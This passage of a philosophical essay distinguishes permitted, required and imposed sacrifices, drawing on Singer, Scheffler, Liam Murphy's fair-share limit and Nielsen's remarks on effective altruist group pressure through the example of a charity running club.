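Whether a sacrifice is permitted, whether it is required and whether someone else may impose it are separate questions. A runner who knows the risks may generally run 150 kilometres a week for the hospital, within whatever limits there are on consent. Singer would say she has to if nothing else she could do would help as much, while Scheffler would say she may stop sooner. Even if Singer is right, it does not follow that the captain may lie to her or lock the gate, because people have many duties that nobody may force them to carry out, such as being grateful to their parents.

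Governments impose some sacrifices, and they are not always wrong to do so. A tax for a children's hospital takes money from people who would have preferred to keep it, but it takes only a little from each and also collects from people who would never have volunteered. In 1993 the philosopher Liam Murphy proposed that people need give only as much as they would have to if everyone did their share. Suppose a thousand people could buy a £50,000 machine by giving £50 each, but only ten are willing to contribute. Singer's argument might require those ten to give £5,000 each, whereas Murphy's would require £50 each. A £50 tax on everyone would pay for the machine without requiring a large sacrifice from anyone.

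Murphy's limit is less attractive when someone needs rescuing. If two children are drowning in a pond and the only other passer-by walks away, someone who has pulled out one child can hardly justify going home by saying he has done his share.

A country's saving is also partly imposed, because it binds people who voted against it and children who could not vote. If a few frugal families save two-thirds of their income for their descendants, that is largely their own choice, though their children might object. A government that makes the poorest families save that much, for people who will be nine times as rich as anyone in the country could be now, is using those families as Herzen's caryatids.

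Groups can also make a permitted sacrifice almost required without anyone ordering it. Nielsen points out that effective altruist organisations send clear and compelling messages about how to do the most good, but leave each member to discover where to stop. The sponsored club might put similar pressure on its runners by posting each one's distance beside the hospital's appeal. If the captain wants to leave the choice to his runners, he could tell them how much is enough and stop posting their names.
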